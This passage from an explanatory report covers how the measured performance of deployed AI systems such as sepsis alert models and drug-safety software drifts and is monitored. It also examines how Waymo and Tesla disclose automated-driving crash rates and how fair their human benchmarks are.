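| Logistic regression without diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

In October 2015 the hospital switched to a new edition of the standard diagnosis codes (from ICD-9 to ICD-10). The neural network had learned only the old codes and could not use the new ones. Its accuracy fell much less when the codes were left out of its inputs.

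Yang and colleagues call the change of codes a major cause of the decline. That holds for the neural network, but the simpler logistic regression lost about 0.08 with or without the codes, so something else was affecting it. This matters because Epic's first version was also a form of logistic regression. One possible cause is a change in how staff tested for infection. Screening for the resistant bacterium MRSA, for example, fell by 86% between the first and last periods. The sepsis definition depends partly on when staff take samples, so the average recorded onset moved from 9 to 12 hours into the stay, which changed the outcome the models had to predict.

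The study also shows that an ordinary test can hide this decay. When Yang and colleagues trained and tested the neural network on patients from all years mixed together, its AUROC was 0.787, higher than in any single period of the other test. A developer who split old records at random would publish that figure, but at a hospital that installed a model in 2010 and never updated it, the AUROC could fall to 0.525 by the end of the decade. The researchers tested imitations of Epic's product and did not retrain them, so these figures don't measure the product itself.

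Drug safety databases face similar changes. MedDRA, the medical terminology they use to code adverse events, has a new version twice a year. New products can also change the mix of reports quickly. COVID-19 vaccines, for example, led to millions of reports, which the vigiMatch developers left out of their evaluation.

A supplier's update can immediately make a disclosed figure out of date. Michigan used an alert threshold of 6 with Epic's first version, but the second version found 60% of its cases at a threshold of 14. A hospital that switched versions and kept the old threshold would have had far more alerts than planned. The hospital would at least have known about the switch, whereas a supplier that runs a language model on its own servers may be able to change the model without the deploying organisation noticing.

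### Monitoring after deployment

An organisation needs to watch for changes in the software and changes in the data, and one test can't do both jobs.

To catch changes in the software, staff keep a fixed set of inputs with their outputs and correct answers, and run it again before each update. They should compare the results item by item. If the old version gets 900 of 1,000 stored reports right and the new one gets 905, the new version may have corrected 50 old errors and introduced 45 new ones. Reviewers who had learned where the old version fails wouldn't know to look for the new errors, so someone should read all 45 before the update goes live. It is also worth running the set every month, even if the supplier has announced no changes. If the output normally varies between runs, staff need to know by how much, so they don't mistake ordinary variation for an update.

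A fixed test set can't reveal changes in the data. If the Boston hospital had kept testing its neural network on patients from 2008–2010, the AUROC would have stayed at 0.729 every year. To catch these changes, staff have to label a sample of recent cases. For vigiMatch2025, whose measured precision on drug reports was 54%, they would need to check about 195 flagged pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 44%. At 50 pairs a month, that would take about four months.

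Simple counts give an earlier warning because they don't require anyone to label data. Staff can track the share of items the system flags, the share of empty fields and the number of codes it doesn't recognise. In Boston, the number of unrecognised codes would have jumped in October 2015.

Monitoring gets harder when people act on the system's output. Doctors who receive a sepsis alert may order blood cultures and antibiotics, and researchers applying the Sepsis-3 definition use those orders to decide who had a suspected infection. If 13 of 100 alerts are correct, and the alerts lead doctors to order tests and treatment that bring five more patients within the definition, the measured precision rises to 18% although the model is no better. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their 2026 results and that the problem has no standard solution. They were somewhat reassured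 that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived. Running the new version beside the old one without showing its alerts would avoid most of the problem, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

### Change plans agreed in advance

In the United States, a significant change to an AI medical device can require a new FDA submission, which has given manufacturers a reason to avoid improvements. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission.

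The FDA's guidance on planned changes to AI devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that each plan have three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a sepsis tool might plan to retrain it each year on recent patients and release the new version only if recall falls by no more than two percentage points on a test set not used in retraining. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, changes that the developer specified in advance and that the first assessment covered don't count as a substantial modification.

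If the protocol has the maker compare each new version with the one before it, five updates could each lose two points of recall and pass, for a total loss of ten points. Comparing every version with the one the regulator first approved prevents this. The test set also needs recent patients, for the reason the Boston records show.

Drug safety software usually falls outside these rules, but a company can put much the same terms in a contract. It could require the supplier to give 60 days' notice of a new version, keep the old version running during that period, and share its own test results for both versions.

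#### The FDA's request for comment

Change plans deal with changes that the manufacturer makes, but an AI device's performance can also decline in use without any change to the software. On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure performance in actual use. It asked which metrics and data sources to use, what should trigger a response when performance drops, and how users' behaviour affects the results. The request created no duties, and comments were due by 1 December 2025.

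Since then, the FDA has mainly continued to consult, through its discussion paper on generative AI. It has not yet finalized its guidance on AI-enabled devices, in which it asks manufacturers for a monitoring plan.

### When to tell users about new results

Results vary by chance from month to month, and staff who are notified of every small change will stop reading the notices. A workable rule is to tell users when a new result would change what they should do, or when it differs from the published figure by more than chance can explain. Suppose a new sample of 200 flagged vigiMatch pairs has a precision of 40%, against the published 54% from 100 pairs. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 2 to 26 points, so users should hear about it.

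| Event | What users need to know | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The supplier releases a new version | New results, new threshold, examples of changed output | Before the switch |
| Monitoring shows a real fall in performance | The new figure, which cases it affects, what to check by hand | As soon as staff confirm it |
| An independent test contradicts the published figure | Both figures and the reason they differ | When the test comes out |
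| Someone finds an error in the original evaluation | The corrected figure and the decisions it may have affected | Immediately |
| Monitoring finds no change | The date and size of the latest check | In a regular update |

Developers have the least incentive to fill in the third row. A sepsis model's information sheet could list "0.76–0.83 in our test, 0.63 at Michigan" and briefly explain that the two evaluations defined sepsis differently, so that a hospital could decide which definition was closer to its own. Each figure also needs a date and a version number. Developers should keep earlier figures visible, because a reader who sees only the latest one can't tell whether performance is rising or falling.

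Updates also have to reach the people who still use an old version. Wong and colleagues report that as of August 2025, four years after the Michigan evaluation, 95 organisations used Epic's second sepsis model and more than 100 still used the first.

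## How is the safety of automated driving disclosed?

In the United States, anyone can download a running count of crashes involving automated cars, whereas nobody publishes a running count of the sepsis cases that Epic's two versions miss. A car's software makes a continuous stream of small decisions with no answer key to score them against, so companies and researchers report how often something bad happens per distance driven, usually as crashes per million miles, instead of precision and recall. Calculating this rate takes both crash and mileage counts, but US rules require companies to report only the crashes.

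### What companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has collected crash reports since 2021 under a Standing General Order, a legal demand addressed to named companies. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers Level 2 driver assistance, where the car steers and brakes but a person must watch the road throughout, and automated driving at Levels 3 to 5, where the software does all the driving in at least some conditions. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

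| Result of the crash | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving (Levels 3–5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Within five days |
| Other damage above $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Damage of $1,000 or less | No report | By the 15th of the next month, if the automated car hit something or no other vehicle was involved |

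A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. The reporting deadline starts when the company learns of a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit. A manufacturer whose cars send back data will therefore learn of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, and may look worse because it has better information.

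NHTSA publishes companies' crash reports every month after removing personal information. Companies can claim trade secrecy for only three fields: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. These three fields would best help an outsider work out why a crash happened and whether an update fixed the cause.

In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA kept the order unchanged, declining to add a mileage requirement. It described the order as an early warning of defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and noted that it can ask for mileage during an investigation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, points out in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that outsiders can't calculate crash rates for companies that don't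 disclose their driverless mileage. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, discloses its mileage voluntarily, but other companies don't.

Raw crash counts are easy to misread. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) gives 797 federally reported crashes involving Waymo's cars in six months. But in 41% of all Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. The 2025 amendment also stopped requiring companies to report many minor collisions, so a lower count after June 2025 wouldn't show that the cars had become safer. NHTSA says that under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes reported driver assistance systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa.

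The United States has no performance standard for automated driving yet. In July 2026 NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for one, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026).

European authorities, by contrast, approve a vehicle type before sale. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to report serious safety problems promptly and performance in use every year. UN Regulation 171 sets similar duties for driver assistance. These reports go to the authorities, and neither rule creates a public crash database like the American one. The public and even some regulators may therefore see mainly what a company chooses to show them. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) describes how Tesla presented regulators in Sweden and the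 Netherlands with its own published figures, which researchers consider misleading.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes the number of crashes its cars had and estimates of the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and injuries to anyone involved. The counts and intervals below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, treating the human rate as exact.

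| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |

The difference between Waymo and human drivers varies widely by type of crash, which the average doesn't show. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 for human drivers, and seven with pedestrians, compared with 93. It had 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, compared with 169. Those 88 make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes, and the comparison doesn't show how often another driver ran into the back of a Waymo car.

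Some of the city figures are much weaker evidence than they seem. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in the Atlanta area, where it had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, and a car exactly as safe as a human driver would have had none about 15% of the time.

#### How Waymo built the human benchmark

Waymo starts from police-reported crashes and total miles driven by passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates tend to be higher in dense areas.

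Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's rate, like each driver's, covers only its own cars and miles, so the fair benchmark counts crashed vehicles. In 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the lower figure as the benchmark for a robotaxi fleet would understate human drivers' crash rate by over 40%.

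For injuries, Waymo also corrects for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that are never reported to police. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower. The correction is a national estimate and may not fit these cities, but Waymo's rate is lower with or without it. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

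Differences between cities in Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers depend more on the human benchmark than on the software. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Phoenix (0.56), but the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate is therefore 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 71% lower in Phoenix.

#### Criticisms

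The comparison covers only surface streets in cities with little snow, so it doesn't support claims about motorways or snowy conditions. It also doesn't adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

Critics cited by Infobae object that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars, so the result may largely reflect automatic emergency braking. A study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25 million miles, provides some evidence against this. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explained little of the gap. However, Waymo took part in the study and described it as still under peer review.

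Waymo's own researchers also did much of the underlying work, but outsiders can check it because Waymo publishes its miles by area and the NHTSA report number of every crash it counts. The IIHS made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged which of the remaining 736 a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 22%, including 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 such crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. With 64 Waymo crashes, the 95% interval for the 68% reduction is about 60% to 76%.

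The IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. This agreement is good evidence that Waymo's analysis isn't slanted, but both analyses rely on crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied. Their results differ more for individual cities. The IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

A crash rate also leaves out harm without a collision, such as when a robotaxi blocks a junction for ten minutes. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, an automated vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that safety dashboards can serve as public relations, playing down traffic jams, minor incidents and unusual situations.

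### Tesla's figures for driver assistance

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system despite its name, so the driver has to watch the road. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* reports Tesla's figures from autumn 2026 for the previous 12 months in North America. Cars using FSD drove 9.48 billion miles and had 1,579 "major collisions", in which an airbag or other restraint deployed. Tesla reports miles per collision, but its figures convert to about 0.17 major collisions per million miles.

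| Driving | Miles per major collision | Major collisions per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla with FSD on | 6,006,200 | 0.17 |
| Tesla driven by hand, with safety features such as automatic braking | 2,031,221 | 0.49 |
| US average, as estimated by Tesla | 660,164 | 1.51 |

Tesla reports that Full Self-Driving (FSD) has nine times fewer major collisions than the US average. Reuters' *Tesla's AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech* examined an earlier claim of ten times fewer and found that Tesla had compared its airbag crashes with a federal crash rate that included much less severe accidents. Ten of the 11 traffic safety researchers Reuters consulted called Tesla's report misleading marketing, and Tesla didn't answer detailed questions. Head Topics' *Tesla's FSD Safety Claims Under Fire*, a summary of the investigation, says that counting only airbag crashes for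 both Tesla and the US average cuts the advantage from tenfold to about threefold. The threefold figure still doesn't account for vehicle age, which averages 4.1 years for Teslas and 12.8 for all US cars.

Waymo's benchmark suggests that the same problem affects the newer figures. Human drivers on city streets in Waymo's areas have 1.06 crashes that deploy their own airbags per million miles. Tesla's estimated US average is higher, at 1.51, even though it includes motorways, where crashes are less frequent. Tesla also counts crashes that deploy other restraints, which could account for part of the difference.

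Hand-driven Teslas are a better comparator because the cars and sensors are much the same. But drivers decide when to turn FSD on, so it may be used on safer roads. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose FSD made no difference to safety, and every Tesla had 0.25 major collisions per million miles on motorways and 1 on other roads. If 58% of FSD miles and 30% of hand-driven miles were on motorways, FSD would have 0.57 major collisions per million miles and hand drivers 0.78, so FSD would appear to prevent 27% of them. Only the 58% has a source. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, cites Tesla's October report as putting 42% of FSD miles off the highway.

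Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before the crash, while NHTSA's order uses a 30-second window. If a driver takes over in an emergency and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving, which lowers FSD's reported crash rate and raises the rate for the manual driving it is compared with.

Tesla and Waymo cannot be validly ranked by their rates of crashes with an airbag deployment. Tesla's rate of 0.17 per million miles is lower than Waymo's 0.29, which counts deployments in any vehicle, but higher than Waymo's 0.05, which counts only those in Waymo's own cars.

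| | Waymo | Tesla FSD (Supervised) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has to prevent the crash | The software | The software and an attentive driver |
| Roads | City streets in five areas | Wherever the driver turns it on, including motorways |
| Main benchmark | Human drivers in the same areas | Tesla's estimate for the whole country |
| Data for checking | Report numbers and miles by area | Totals, without exact dates |

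Tesla's rate measures how the driver and the software perform together, like the tests of doctors using AI, so it can't show what would happen if the driver stopped paying attention.

### How many miles does a claim about deaths need?

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Human drivers in the United States have very roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. At that rate, by the same rule as for the low-risk trial participants, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its cars do better. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would fall just short even with no deaths.

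No company can count on a perfect record, so the table also shows the distance needed for an 80% chance of demonstrating a real improvement, with a 5% risk of claiming one that doesn't exist.

| True rate of fatal crashes compared with human drivers | Miles needed |
| --- | --- |
| None at all | 300 million |
| 80% lower | About 630 million |
| 50% lower | About 2 billion |
| 20% lower | About 14 billion |

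Waymo's reported total grew by 50 million miles between its last two reports. At that pace, it would need about 35 more reports to reach 2 billion miles, though its growing fleet may get there sooner. Waymo also pools miles from all its software versions, so by then many of those miles would come from software no longer on the road. Tesla's drivers cover enough distance in a year to detect a halving of fatal crashes, but Tesla would still need to publish the number of deaths and find a fair comparison.

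Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. Waymo groups the two together, which also prevents a system from looking safer if it turned injuries into deaths. But three crashes are too few to show whether deaths fell as much as injuries did.

### What medicine and drug safety could borrow

The most useful practice to copy is Waymo's continuing publication of its safety data. Its release notes explain each change in data or method and link to older versions (Waymo, 2025). Readers need these notes because the figures change for several reasons. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.1 million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. The current figures are 0.67 and 3.77, following expansion to new cities and changes in method. The early rate implies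 only about three crashes, so the interval for the reduction was wide, at roughly 56% to 97%. An FDA summary, by contrast, usually describes the evidence at authorisation and is not updated as the device and its patients change.

A common denominator would also help. Makers of sepsis models could publish false alerts per 1,000 patient-days at each hospital, and drug companies could publish wrongly merged reports per 100,000 processed. Regulators would have to require the denominator, since most automated driving companies haven't disclosed theirs voluntarily.

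The numerator is harder to copy in drug safety because an airbag deployment is hard to overlook, whereas a missed adverse event usually leaves no trace. A drug company that never sampled the articles its software discarded could truthfully report that it knew of no missed events. Police records also provide an imperfect human benchmark for driving, but no agency records how many duplicate reports human assessors miss.

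Drug safety also has no obvious equivalent of the mile as a denominator for error rates. vigiMatch2025's false alarms look negligible per pair of reports compared, but nearly half of the drug pairs it flags are false alarms. Companies would have to agree on a rate that reflects the work or harm errors cause, such as false alarms per 100 flagged pairs for the assessors who check them.
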